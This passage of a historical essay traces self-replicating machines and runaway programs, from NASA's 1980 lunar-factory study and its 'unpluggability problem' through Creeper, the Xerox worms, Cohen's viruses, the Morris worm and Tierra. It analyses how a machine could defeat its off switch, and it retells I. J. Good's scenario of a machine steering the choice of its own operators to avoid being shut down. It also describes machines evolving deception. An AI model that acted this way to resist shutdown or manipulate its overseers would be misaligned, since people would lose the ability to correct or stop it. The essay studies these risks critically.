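Alex Ellery, whose work on limiting interstellar probes is discussed above, proposed a later version of the generation counter in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (2022). Ellery is a space engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa who has 3D-printed electric motors as a step towards a self-replicating machine for the Moon. He based his counter on telomeres, the protective caps on the ends of chromosomes. Telomeres lose between 50 and 200 units of DNA each time a human cell divides, which limits how many times it can divide (the Hayflick limit).

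Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* describes a proposed way to limit how many generations a self-copying machine can produce. The machine stores its instructions in a row of magnetic memory cells, with blank cells in front. The copying device settles on the first cell but starts copying at the second, so each generation is one cell shorter. Early generations lose only blank cells, but once those run out, the next copy starts to lose instructions. Designers set the number of generations by choosing how many blank cells to include.

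This is better than having a program check a stored number, because the limit comes from the way the copier moves and there is no separate instruction to delete or ignore. It still leaves two gaps. First, the tail limits the number of generations but not the number of copies each machine can make. Over 24 generations, two copies per machine would give a total of about 34 million machines, and ten copies per machine would give more than a trillion trillion, so the designers would also need to limit the copies per machine. The second gap is what Ellery calls "cancerous runaway". Cancer cells get past their limit with telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds the caps, and anything that lengthened a machine's tail would have the same effect.

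Ellery told Universe Today that he was not convinced the grey goo scenario was realistic, since machines can spread only as far as their resources allow. He works on limits partly because people ask him about uncontrolled copying more than anything else. His earlier paper with the computer scientist A. E. Eiben, *To evolve or not to evolve?* (2019), examined how to stop the machines from evolving. Ellery says the measures they explored included error-correcting codes and kill switches that cut off centrally supplied resources. He thinks only the codes would suit an interstellar probe, which is too far away for anyone to cut off its supplies.

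A kill switch of that kind is probably the strongest measure in these proposals, because reprogramming a machine cannot supply a material it has no way to obtain. It also conflicts directly with the 1980 team's aim of "closure", their term for a factory's ability to supply all its own materials, parts and assembly methods. They believed that complete closure was possible in principle but that partial closure might make more economic sense in the near term. Any part that still had to come from Earth would give people there a way to stop the factory, so greater closure would leave them with fewer ways to do it. Drexler's 2004 argument also relied on a machine's dependence on outside supplies, and the Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* calls self-replication a poor criterion for judging the risk of a runaway.

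### The unpluggability problem

The team observed that many people take comfort in thinking they can always pull the plug. The team doubted this, and remarked that an artificial system might learn to prevent it, much as people learn to defend themselves against other people. They cited Frank George's 1977 book *Machine Takeover* for that comparison. They called the difficulty the "unpluggability problem", a confusing name because by an "unpluggable" machine they meant one that nobody can unplug.

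They first asked whether it is logically possible to design an internal mechanism that lets an outsider interrupt the machine, and that the machine can never get around by reprogramming or rebuilding itself. They then restated this as whether it is impossible to build a machine that nobody can unplug, which is a different question. A single machine with a reliable off switch would answer the first question but not the second, which covers every machine that anyone could ever build.

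The team did not answer either form of the question, but considered a more practical version of how simple a machine could be and still discover and defeat a disabling mechanism placed inside it. They reached no firm conclusions, but thought such a machine would need at least four capabilities, a list they credited to a personal communication from Gravander.

1. Concept formation, which the team also called "abduction". The machine must be able to arrive at an idea that nobody gave it, such as the idea of a device that can disable it.
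2. Self-inspection, so that it can find the device.
3. Automatic programming, meaning that it can write new programs for itself.
4. Reconfiguration, or the ability to alter its own hardware, which matters most when the plug is a physical one.

They wrote that a machine without any one of these "probably could not figure out" how to prevent its own deactivation. They called it an urgent question whether all four together would be enough. The four are almost certainly not enough, since the machine would also need time, tools and a reason to act, and the list includes no motive.

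The list is a sensible account of how a machine might work out for itself that it contains a cut-off and then remove it, but it is doubtful that every item is necessary. A machine that already had a full description of itself would not need to inspect anything. A machine that learned by trial and error might come to repeat whatever had kept it running without forming the concept of a switch. The maintenance routine that removes an undocumented part would not need that concept either. A hospital's emergency generator has no intelligence, yet it keeps the lights on during a power cut because an engineer foresaw the cut and designed it to do so.

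The greater problem is that a switch is useful only if somebody is willing and able to use it. In 1970 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had already argued that machines might design better machines in an accelerating series, described how a machine might influence the people who controlled it. He was responding to the suggestion that people should simply be ready to cut off the power. In the passage, reprinted in the timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the machine could recommend the appointment of its own operators. It could advise paying them well, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good advised watching the machine's "motivation", as people should with politicians.

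Good's machine never touches its own wiring. It would need some understanding of people, which perhaps counts as concept formation, but it doesn't need the other three capabilities. The scenario relies heavily on human cooperation. In the early stages the machine can only advise, and its owners could protect themselves by refusing its advice about who guards the switch. By the time it can have people executed, it already governs the country, and control of the power supply matters little. The early steps are more convincing than the later ones, because a well-paid, experienced operator would not alarm anyone. When Turing remarked that people might turn off the power at strategic moments, he assumed that someone would recognise those moments, but the people in Good's story have little reason to.

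Good hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. The NASA team, which met that year, cited his 1965 paper on ultraintelligent machines but not this one.

A large population of machines can be impossible to stop even if none of its members has any of the four capabilities. The team's own small replicators are an example, since each might have a working switch that nobody can reach in time. The machine in Epstein's 1995 prediction is likewise impossible to switch off because it has copies on a great many computers. In the team's next pages, on the "sociobiology" of machines, they described how a machine that copied itself at the expense of its other work might come to dominate the population without planning to.

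Dependence is the hardest case for the list, and the team raised it just before leaving it out. They asked whether people at that time could unplug all their computers, or "unplug" the Social Security Administration, the agency that pays American pensions. They thought that undoing the industrial revolution would kill hundreds of millions of people. None of these things has formed a concept or inspected itself. People could still switch them off but do not, because they could not bear the consequences.

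People who depend on a machine can still build a replacement, or accept the loss if the machine becomes dangerous enough. They would have neither option if the machine had disabled its own cut-off. But this difference shrinks as switching the machine off becomes more harmful, and switching it off does the least harm before anyone relies on it. The team also concluded that people should study how to keep such machines beneficial before adopting them widely.

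They were not certain that people should keep the switch. They described the wish to retain ultimate control as "by no means a foregone conclusion", and suggested that if machines ever developed social behaviour as subtle as ours, it might be right to emancipate them quietly. Such a machine would not need to disable its switch, because its owners would think it wrong to turn it off.

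## What did the first worms and viruses show about losing control of a program?

NASA's lunar factory stayed on paper, but by the time of the study a few programmers had already needed to stop a self-copying program.

### Benford's code and Creeper

The earliest case is known mainly from the memory of Gregory Benford, a physicist who was learning to write science fiction. In 1969 he worked at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, where researchers sometimes sent each other programs containing stray "bad code" that upset other work. He realized that someone could do this deliberately. In an afterword dated November 1999, in *The Scarred Man Returns*, Benford recalled writing a few lines of Fortran that told the computer to attach the same lines to programs going to a certain terminal. The lines turned up in other programs within hours and in a lot of unrelated code by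 the next day. He stopped the spread by sending out a message that identified the lines, and he warned the people in charge of the main computer that someone could do the same thing with worse intentions. Because his code attached itself to other programs, it was a virus by Reynolds' definition.

Benford later gave a different account in *Catch Me If You Can*, a column for Communications of the ACM. He said he had released the code on the ARPANET, the Defense Department's research network and the forerunner of the Internet, and that his warning was a memo. The 1999 version, in which he used the laboratory's own system first and the ARPANET afterwards, is easier to believe because the ARPANET joined only four sites at the end of 1969, and Livermore was not one of them. The best evidence from the time is his short story about a self-copying program named VIRUS, which Mullins (2019), in *Antedating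 "virus" of the computer type*, traced to the May 1970 issue of the magazine Venture. The story shows that Benford had the idea by then, but not that he tried it.

Creeper, which Bob Thomas wrote in 1971 at the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, was much tamer than its legend and is better documented. Coding Horror's *Core War* reprints a version of the legend in which copies of Creeper crowded out useful work until somebody wrote a second program, Reaper, to hunt them down. The reprinted text also suggests that the story is a blend of two other programs. But Creeper did exist, and Ray Tomlinson, who wrote Reaper, described both programs to the blogger js in *Q&A with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper "Virus"*.

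Thomas was working on a way to move a job to a computer that was less busy or already held the data the job needed. Creeper demonstrated this by starting to print a file on one machine, stopping, and moving to another with its files. Tomlinson then made a version that sometimes left a copy behind. He realised that a bug could keep such a program copying itself and jumping between sites for ever, which led him to write Reaper, although he also said his only motive was the satisfaction of having done it. At most 28 computers could have received Creeper. Their operators had agreed to install the software it travelled on, the team ran it only a few times, and Tomlinson said it caused no unintended problems. He called it "more like an allergy test than a common cold". Reaper's job was easy because it could keep a list of every machine where a copy might be.

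### The Xerox worms

John Shoch and Jon Hupp, at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center in California, had more than 100 desktop computers on one local network, most of them idle at night. They wanted to use them as a single large machine. Their first account, *Notes on the "Worm" programs*, is dated May 1980, a month before NASA's meeting at Pajaro Dunes. *The "Worm" Programs* (1982), the full paper, explains how the system worked. They took the name "worm" from a tapeworm program in a John Brunner novel.

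A worm consisted of several segments, each running on a different computer. A segment looked for an idle machine by trying one address after another. When a machine signaled that it was free, the segment sent it a request to restart and load a copy of the worm. The segments regularly exchanged reports, and if one stopped reporting, the others found a replacement. As precautions, Shoch and Hupp designed the worms so that they could not take over a machine that was running something else, and included no code for writing to a local disk. Users could reclaim their computers at any time by restarting them.

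One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines as a test. By morning, dozens of computers had crashed. When anyone restarted one, the worm soon loaded itself again and the machine crashed. Surviving segments of the worm were still running somewhere in a large building, and some of the computers were behind locked doors. Shoch and Hupp guessed that a copy had been corrupted on its way between machines, so that it crashed each new computer before it could become a working segment. The worm therefore never reached its full size and kept searching for more machines.

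If their guess is right, the damaged copies were like von Neumann's sterile mutants. They still did harm because the working segments kept replacing them.

Because of what they called an "ill-formed but very real concern", Shoch and Hupp had already prepared a special network message that would make every segment of the worm stop, whatever it was doing. They sent the message and the worm stopped, but about 100 dead machines were left around the building.

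Later tests showed that a worm could also outgrow its limits without any damaged code. If a two-segment worm had one segment at each end of a cable and somebody disconnected the middle, each segment would lose contact with the other and start a replacement on another machine. When the connection returned, there would be two worms occupying four machines. Shoch and Hupp reduced such failures by making the segments exchange more information and shut themselves down if they repeatedly failed to receive reports. They also wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that could shrink or stop any worm that grew past a set size. After this test period, the worms ran without trouble until people stopped them, in one case for more than a month. The worms displayed a cartoon of the day on people's screens, placed wake-up calls by telephone and tested network connections on as many as 120 machines.

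### Cohen's viruses

Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, conceived his virus on 3 November 1983 as a demonstration for a weekly computer security seminar. His supervisor, Len Adleman, suggested calling it a virus. Cohen wrote it in eight hours and got permission to try it on a shared Unix computer (Cohen 1984, *Experiments with Computer Viruses*). He put the virus into a new program that drew diagrams of people's files and announced the program on the system's bulletin board. Whenever somebody ran an infected program, the virus could use that person's permissions to alter other programs.

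In each of five trials, Cohen gained complete control of the system in less than an hour. The average was under 30 minutes and the fastest under five. He had expected to succeed, but not so quickly. Even people who knew about the attack were infected. He had avoided relying on software faults, so the results showed that ordinary sharing of programs was enough for the attack to work.

In July 1984 Fred Cohen wrote another virus, for a computer that used the stricter Bell-LaPadula security model, which keeps secret information from flowing down to people without clearance. The virus spread from a lower security level to a higher one, which the model allows. He then measured how programs passed between users on two more systems and found that a few "social" users did most of the sharing. Protecting those few would have slowed a virus greatly. Administrators were the riskiest users because they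 tended to try new programs as soon as somebody announced them.

Cohen kept control of his viruses. In the Unix trials he carried out every infection by hand and cleaned the files afterwards. He showed that a virus could take over a system before its administrators would normally notice. After the first trials, the administrators banned further security experiments on their computer. At another site, the security officer refused to read his proposals. Three years after his 1984 paper, Cohen asked the National Science Foundation for money to study countermeasures, according to *Decades after creation, viruses defy cure* (Lemos, 2003). He said it refused because the subject "wasn't of current interest".

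### What Cohen proved

In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), Cohen also proved that no program can examine any other program and always decide correctly whether it is a virus. He used the same kind of argument as Turing's 1936 proof that no program can always tell whether another will ever stop.

1. Suppose that a perfect detector exists, and call it D. Given any program, it answers "virus" or "not a virus" and is always right.
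2. Write a new program that contains D and uses it to examine the new program itself.
3. Have the new program do nothing harmful if D answers "virus", and infect other programs if D answers "not a virus".
4. If D answers "virus", the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus and D is wrong.
5. If D answers "not a virus", the program spreads, so it is a virus and D is wrong again.

D is wrong either way, and the same argument works against any other detector, so no detector can be perfect. Cohen used a similar argument to prove that no program can always tell whether two altered versions of a virus are equivalent. Watching what programs do instead of reading their code does not solve the problem, because some legitimate programs also copy themselves into others, as a compiler does when it produces a new version of itself.

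The proof is sound, but it rules out only a detector that is right about every possible program. A detector that rejects every program would never miss a virus, though it would be useless. The proof also leaves room for more useful detectors that make a tolerable number of mistakes. The contradictory program in the proof matters little in practice, because if D wrongly calls it a virus, it stays harmless and the only result is a false alarm. A computer that runs only programs from an approved list does not need D, although its owner gives up the free sharing that Cohen wanted to preserve.

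Cohen wrote that any particular virus can be detected by some scheme, but that for every scheme there is a virus that can get around it. He suggested accepting both false alarms and misses to catch many viruses, and expected viruses and defences to keep adapting to each other. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) sums up the problem as impossible but not hopeless.

Cohen's remarks about removing viruses matter more for control. If people keep a system running while they clean it, the remaining copies can reinfect repaired programs. They must then clean faster than the virus spreads, or isolate or shut down part of the system. NASA's team had found the same condition for its predator machines.

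### Time's cover story

By September 1988, viruses were common enough on personal computers for Time magazine to put them on its cover. Time's *Invasion of the Data Snatchers* explained to a general audience the main reason networks made runaway programs harder to control. Operators could shut down an isolated computer if a program got out of hand, but a self-copying program on connected computers could be devastating. The article's examples were mostly vandalism. One program erased everything on a computer and displayed "GOTCHA!", while another showed an animation of the singer Madonna as it deleted the user's files.

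The magazine also described an argument about whether to discuss viruses openly. Programmers at a few laboratories had played Core War, a game between self-copying programs, and kept its details from the public. Then in 1983 Ken Thompson, who wrote the first version of Unix, described a self-copying program in a prize lecture and urged his listeners to try it. Robert Courtney, a computer consultant, told Time that "when we talk viruses, we create viruses". Others thought the danger was real enough to discuss openly. Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, began to take it seriously after viruses infected some of his associates' computers, though he added that it was not "the fall of Western civilization".

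Time named three inventors of Core War, including Robert Morris of Bell Laboratories. About five weeks later, his son released a worm on the Internet.

### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student at Cornell University. According to the Second Circuit's appeal judgment, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to demonstrate the weaknesses of network security with a program that would spread widely, use little computer time and attract no attention. On 2 November 1988 he released it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide where it came from.

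Morris designed the worm to check whether a computer already had a copy and, if it did, not to add another. He saw that other programmers could block the worm by making their computers falsely report a copy, so he made it copy itself anyway on every seventh such report. He greatly underestimated how often copies of the worm would check the same computer. He also expected each machine to lose its copies when its owners shut it down, typically every week or two.

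The plan was sensitive to how often copies tried to infect a machine. As a rough example, if other copies try an infected machine once a day and its owners restart it every ten days, it gathers one or two extra copies between restarts. If they try it once a minute, it gathers about 200 in a single day. The rate also rises as the worm spreads, because more copies are trying to infect each machine. Spafford (1989), who studied the decompiled code, describes the rule a little differently in *The Internet Worm*. He says one worm in seven never checked for others and so never gave way to them. He too thought this was probably the main reason machines became overloaded.

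The rule Morris had added to stop people from switching the worm off made it multiply out of control. The program had none of the four capabilities on the NASA team's list and didn't need them, because Morris had planned its behavior in advance. The extra copies also exposed the worm. With fewer of them, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer, as Epstein later expected his machine mind to do.

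*With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), written at MIT, gives the fullest record of the next two days. The worm had reached computers at Stanford by 9 p.m. and at Berkeley by 11 p.m. A group at MIT's Media Lab killed some strange processes, assumed the fault was local and went out for dinner. MIT's Statistics Center spent hours trying to clean its machines, but they kept reinfecting one another, as Cohen had warned.

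Morris soon realised what was happening and called a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth. At 3:34 a.m. on Thursday, Sudduth posted an anonymous warning with instructions for stopping the worm. It did almost no good, because the congested network held it up and other people had worked out the remedies by the time it reached MIT. Eichin and Rochlis put that delay at about 26 hours, although the time stamps they reproduce show about 50.

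Researchers at Berkeley published the first countermeasures early Thursday morning, about twelve hours after the release. By 9 p.m. a group at Purdue University had found another simple way to stop the worm, and Berkeley had repaired the flaws that let it in. The Defense Department cut the links between its network and the ARPANET for almost a day. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors, found that most sites had removed the worm after two days. According to Spafford, some were still disconnected more than three weeks later.

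The worm destroyed no data, but the court estimated that dealing with it cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000. GAO warned that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage. A judge sentenced Morris to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

The best-known figure, 6,000 infected computers, has much less evidence behind it than the others. On Thursday evening two MIT officials told a television crew that the Internet had 60,000 computers and that perhaps 10 per cent of MIT's own 2,000 had the worm. Eichin and Rochlis call that percentage "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to all 60,000 computers, and some then wrote that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines. GAO also used the figure, but qualified it with "reportedly".

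About ten camera crews and 25 reporters came to MIT's press conference on Friday. They were disappointed that the worm did nothing they could film, and several seemed pained that it had not brought the world close to war. A friend of Morris's telephoned The New York Times to say that the worm was a harmless experiment that had gone wrong, and accidentally referred to its author by his initials. The newspaper used them to identify him, according to *The Morris Worm*, a page by the FBI. Spafford found that many administrators first learned of the worm from newspapers or television, because warnings normally went out over the network itself.

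### Outrunning an author, and catching up

Morris's failed warning is a strong reason to take runaway programs seriously. His worm had no intelligence and, as far as anyone could tell from its code, no purpose except to spread, yet within hours he could not stop it. Spafford noted that it had no mechanism for halting its own spread. Such a mechanism had worked at once on Xerox's worms. Early on the Friday, as the MIT group watched the worm attack machines, one member compared the experience to the film *Aliens*, and Eichin and Rochlis write that it felt "beyond our control".

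But people regained control, as they had in every earlier case. Benford's code lasted about a day, the Xerox worm a night, and Morris's worm about two days at most sites. Spafford pointed out that the network that spread the worm also let experts across the country exchange copies of it and repairs, which helped them defeat it. Sites that disconnected for safety made this exchange harder. He credited the quick recovery to an informal circle of Unix programmers who knew each other, since no organisation was responsible for security across the Internet. The Defense Department's research agency then set up the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to future emergencies.

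The worm was also relatively easy to stop. It infected only two families of computer, so people could use the others to fight it. It did not change as it spread, so a repair that worked at Berkeley worked everywhere else. Nobody was updating it, and its author was trying to help kill it. A program that altered itself, or that someone wanted to keep running, would have been much harder to remove.

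Personal-computer viruses had that kind of support, and people did not contain them in the same way. Brain, the first important virus for Microsoft's DOS operating system, appeared in January 1986. Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, counts several thousand different viruses within the next seven years. Owners could clean their own machines, but people kept writing new viruses, and nobody could check every floppy disk that might reintroduce an old one.

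## Would the copies evolve into something nobody designed?

People wrote all of the several thousand viruses that appeared after Brain, as well as the variants. Some people who thought about self-copying machines expected the copies to change without human help. They argued that a copy would eventually come out slightly different, the difference would help it spread, and after enough generations the machines would no longer be what their makers had built. Epstein's remark that a machine mind would mutate hinted at this argument.

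### What evolution needs

The argument has four premises.

1. Machines or programs make copies of themselves.
2. The copies sometimes differ from their parents, and they pass the differences on.
3. Some of the differences help a copy to survive or multiply.
4. The process runs for enough generations for small changes to build up.

If all four conditions hold, natural selection will work on machines as it does on animals, even if the machines don't want anything. This would supply what was missing from Epstein's comparison with living things, because a program descended from a long line of copies would have the ancestry that a newly designed one lacks.

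Ordinary software copies easily and quickly, and some viruses clearly spread better than others, but software lacks useful variation. Computers check their data for errors, so most copies are exact, and an error that gets through nearly always breaks the program. In machine code, for example, an instruction to jump to another part of the program usually gives the destination as a number. If one digit changes, the processor jumps to unrelated code. A single extra instruction near the start can make many of those numbers off by one.

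Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, called such languages "brittle", meaning that almost none of the possible programs in them would work. He thought it fortunate that computer viruses and worms could copy themselves but not evolve.

### Machines that neglect their work

The members of NASA's 1980 summer study expected their lunar factories to vary. The design required parents to adjust their offspring to different ground, where a factory might need more of one machine and fewer of another. In a few pages on the "sociobiology of machines", the team asked what natural selection would do to such a population. Sociobiology explains the social behaviour of animals by its effect on how many descendants they leave. Its critics asked where in the genes selfishness or distrust of strangers could be found. The team pointed out that this question is easy to answer for a machine,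 because its behaviour comes from a stored program that can change and pass to its offspring.

They began with a factory that concentrates on copying itself and neglects its other tasks. Its offspring inherit the fault and might soon dominate the population. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 ordinary factories split their effort between making aluminium and copying themselves, and double in number every two years. One faulty factory makes only copies, and its line doubles every year. After 20 years, each group has about a million factories. Ten years later, the faulty factories outnumber the others by more than 30 to one.

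This part of the argument is convincing because it requires few assumptions. Random damage is much more likely to remove an ability than to create one, and here losing an ability is an advantage. The team then described how more complicated behaviour might develop.

1. One machine's program happens to make it repair and supply machines built like itself, and ignore or dismantle the rest. Its relatives help one another and multiply, until the whole population has the trait.
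2. Close inspection is now risky for any machine that might turn out to be a stranger. Machines come to rely on some outward signal of kinship instead.
3. A machine that gives the signal without being a relative gets free repairs and materials, or comes close enough to take the other machine apart. It can spend what it saves on making copies, so deceivers multiply.
4. Machines that happen to detect the deception gain an advantage in turn, while their more trusting relatives waste effort on cheats.

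The team thought unrelated machines might even come to help each other if they lived long, stayed together and could remember who had helped them.

All this depends on machines acquiring entirely new behaviours by chance, and the team did not explain how random changes could produce the necessary code. Kin preference is the least far-fetched of these behaviours, because the designers planned to build much of it in. They wanted each factory to notice when nearby machines, of its own kind or not, were disrupting the system. A population that dismantled anything unfamiliar would also be hard to correct, because it would dismantle any improved model sent from Earth.

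### Programs that could survive mutation

Although nobody could try this on the Moon, programmers could try something like it in a computer's memory. By the late 1980s such work belonged to a new field, artificial life, which studies man-made systems that behave like living ones. Core War, the game between self-copying programs that had worried Time's readers, was a natural place to start because a program does well in it by filling the memory with copies of itself.

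Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, describe how Steen Rasmussen and three colleagues turned the game into an experiment named VENUS, in which programs could mutate. Each memory location received "resources" at a steady rate, and a program could run only where enough of them had collected. When resources were plentiful, simple programs that nobody had written appeared from a partly random starting arrangement, copied themselves and split. They tolerated mutation but never got beyond a fairly simple level. Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Alletta Belin, a lawyer, thought that getting past this limit was probably the central problem in artificial life.

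Thomas Ray, a University of Delaware biologist who had spent years studying rain forests, approached the problem by designing a virtual computer called Tierra (Spanish for "Earth"). It ran as software on a real machine, and Ray made its language forgiving in two ways.

- It had just 32 instructions, each five bits long, with no numbers attached. Every pattern of five bits was a valid instruction, so a flipped bit always produced another one. Ray calculated that Core War's language, which seems to have only ten instructions, really has about 100 billion once one includes the numbers that go with them.
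- Programs found their way by matching patterns, much as molecules in a cell find each other by shape. A jump instruction came with a short pattern such as 0001, and the processor searched nearby for its complement, 1110. A piece of code could therefore move without becoming unreachable.

Ray wrote one program of 80 instructions, which he called the ancestor, and put it into a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. The program located its own beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved that much memory, copied itself there and set the copy running. Tierra flipped a random bit about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so between 3 and 8 per cent of the ancestor's copies contained a flipped bit. When the memory was nearly full, a routine named the reaper removed programs, generally the oldest and those that had made the most errors.

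Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions, which took less than an hour to run on the laptop Ray used to develop the system. A single flipped bit could produce one kind. The ancestor marked the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. The flipped bit made the two patterns the same, so the program identified the start of its copying routine as its own end, calculated its length as 45 instructions and copied only those. The offspring had no copying routine, but Tierra allowed programs to run each other's code, though not to overwrite it, so the offspring could reproduce by running the routine of a nearby ancestor.

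Ray found several more forms as the programs adapted to one another.

| Program | Instructions | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | With its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | With a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | With its own routine, while the 45-instruction parasites died out around it |
| Later parasite | 51 | With the resistant host's routine |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | With its own routine, and by making parasites that used its code copy it instead |
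| Social program | 61 | Only when next to similar programs |
| Cheat | 27 | By sitting between social programs and capturing control as it passed from one to the other |

Ray had designed only the ancestor, and he told the University of Delaware Messenger that he had no idea the others would appear. Parasites also kept the population varied. With mutation switched off, Ray started 20 sizes of host together, and only eight lasted 30 million instructions. When he added the 45-instruction parasite, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite. The cheats resemble the deceivers the NASA team had imagined on the Moon, although Tierra's programs had no kinship signals to fake.

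Copies can evolve into something nobody designed, but in Tierra this did not make them much more capable. The smallest program had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor. Since programs in Tierra had nothing to do except reproduce, short programs that did so quickly had a strong advantage. Ray could get longer programs to evolve by giving them more processor time, and one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions, though longer programs were not necessarily more capable.

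Long programs were also harder to copy intact. Evolution needs some copying errors, but too many destroy what it has produced. At one error per 1,000 instructions, most copies of an 80-instruction program have no errors, while copies of a 1,400-instruction program average more than one. Ray saw two populations die out soon after their programs had grown to between 700 and 1,400 instructions, probably because of copying errors.

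Once a population in Tierra had become varied enough, it could keep evolving without mutations, because some parasites copied inaccurately and moved pieces of code from one program to another. Ralph Merkle, who was working on molecular machines at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory in the early 1990s, feared this kind of mixing. He wanted to keep such machines in a vat, under international law, and said that "the most dangerous thing that could happen to nanotechnology is sex". He thought replicators that could exchange instructions would evolve and cause trouble. Ray's result supports him, since preventing copying errors alone would not have stopped evolution in Tierra. Preventing such exchanges should be fairly easy in a factory, where engineers can give every machine the same instructions and no way to pass them on.

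### Farmer and Belin's forecast

Farmer and Belin predicted that a new class of organisms would probably emerge within 50 to 100 years, or between about 2040 and 2090. People would design the first ones, which would then reproduce and evolve into something else. The time frame came partly from the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who had asked where scientists' efforts would lead in 50 to 100 years. Farmer and Belin were writing for a symposium in his honour.

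Farmer and Belin reasoned from the growth of computing power, which had increased about a thousandfold every 20 years. They estimated that a human brain has ten billion neurons, each switching at 100 bits a second, for a total of a trillion bits a second, and they expected computers to match that by about 2025. If their estimate was wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date would move by only 20 years. They did not think life required that much power, and suspected that the computers of 1990 might already be able to simulate the information processing in a bacterium.

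Software was much harder to predict than hardware. It would have to learn from experience, write other programs, pursue goals in poorly defined surroundings and add to itself when necessary. Farmer and Belin expected artificial life to emerge fully by the middle of the 21st century if such software required only a few conceptual breakthroughs, but it could take much longer if a long series of specialised discoveries was needed. The date therefore depends mostly on a guess about software, and the careful hardware calculations do little to support it.

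Farmer and Belin expected the organisms to evolve very quickly because many of the changes would be deliberate. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck had believed that animals pass on what they acquire during their lives, so that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked young. Biological inheritance doesn't work that way, but culture does, because people can teach what they have learned. In their version, the giraffe decides that a longer neck would be useful and engineers one into its offspring. This would be easier for machines, whose "genes" are computer files. At first people would edit the files, as they already revise the blueprints of cars. More intelligent machines could later edit their own.

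Deliberate change is a good answer to the problem of brittle code. Random changes nearly always break an ordinary program, but a competent programmer's changes usually don't, so a machine that could program well wouldn't need a special language like Tierra's. But such a machine would already be quite intelligent. Farmer and Belin's argument explains how quickly intelligent machines might change, but not how simple replicators would become intelligent. And as long as people do the editing, they can choose which changes to pass on.

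They ended the paper by discussing the consequences for humanity. They thought economic and political pressures would produce artificial life whether or not scientists studied it, and that it might eventually equal or surpass people and compete with them. They didn't consider this enough reason to prevent it. No species lasts forever, they wrote, and humans might be the first to create their own successors, which could be cold and malevolent or much wiser than their makers. They compared the happier outcome to Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End*, in which parents are proud of what their children will achieve but sad that they can't take part.

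Farmer and Belin's most specific warning was about weapons. Once self-reproducing war machines were in use, it might be impossible to dismantle them even if everyone agreed to. They wanted treaties before anyone built such machines, because nuclear weapons had shown how hard it is to agree on disarmament afterwards. They also wanted people to act early because, at least at the beginning, people would decide the organisms' form and "innate drives". They were more hopeful about a treaty than their own reasoning allows. If competition makes artificial life unavoidable, it will also make a military ban hard to keep, though a ban on one use is easier to write than a ban on the whole technology.

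### Were viruses already alive?

Farmer and Belin's main example of something close to artificial life was the computer virus. They listed eight properties of living things, including self-reproduction, a stored self-description and a metabolism. They thought computer viruses had most of these properties but were weak in stability under small changes and in the ability to evolve. They expected that someone would eventually create a virus that could evolve well beyond its original form.

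Spafford, who had analysed the Morris worm, applied the list much more strictly in 1994. Farmer and Belin had said that a computer virus uses the computer's energy much as a biological virus uses a cell's. Spafford replied that the computer would use just as much energy running a game. He also doubted that a computer virus really reproduces itself, because the computer does the work. He compared the virus to the blueprints for a photocopier, which do not build the photocopier. That objection goes too far, because a biological virus also depends on a cell to copy it.

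Spafford's argument about evolution was stronger. Some viruses disguised each new copy by rewriting or encrypting it, but the copies still behaved the same way. Two strains of a Macintosh virus could combine into new forms, though these usually couldn't reproduce. Programmers made every real improvement. Spafford thought that a virus complex enough to evolve would probably be bigger than the operating system it infected, and might not run on enough computers to get started.

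Ray's 80-instruction ancestor evolved only because Tierra made its mutations survivable, so it isn't the counterexample it appears to be. A virus that evolved the same way on ordinary computers would have to carry something like Tierra with it, which supports Spafford's point about size.

Whether viruses were alive made little difference to the people trying to remove them. Programmers created new variants, often so that detection software would miss them, and the software removed the variants it could recognise. This was already the deliberate kind of evolution Farmer and Belin described, in which people engineer the changes. Spafford estimated that the number of infected systems was roughly doubling every year.

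He therefore took the danger of experiments seriously, even though he rejected the idea of living viruses. He wrote that self-reproducing code "is easier to write than to control". He objected to contests for the shortest or most useful virus, and suggested that researchers work on specially built systems so unlike ordinary computers that an escaped program could not run anywhere else.

Others had given similar warnings at the start of the decade. The second conference on artificial life, held in Santa Fe in February 1990, drew about 340 scientists, up from about 160 at the first in 1987 (Yaeger, 1990, *Artificial Life II Conference Report*). Later that month, The New York Times published *Beyond Artificial Intelligence, the Search for Artificial Life* (1990), which reported fears that an experiment on a supercomputer might accidentally release a data-destroying program that nobody could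 wipe out. Russell Brand, a computer scientist who had worked as a government security expert, wanted people to think about the consequences early. "Once things get out they are very hard to control," he told the newspaper. He thought people might have to report infected computers to a government agency within two or three years.

Brand offered no evidence that an evolving program could survive outside the laboratory, and there was good reason to doubt it, because ordinary code breaks easily when changed. But his advice did not depend on programs evolving, since the Morris worm had got out of control without doing so.

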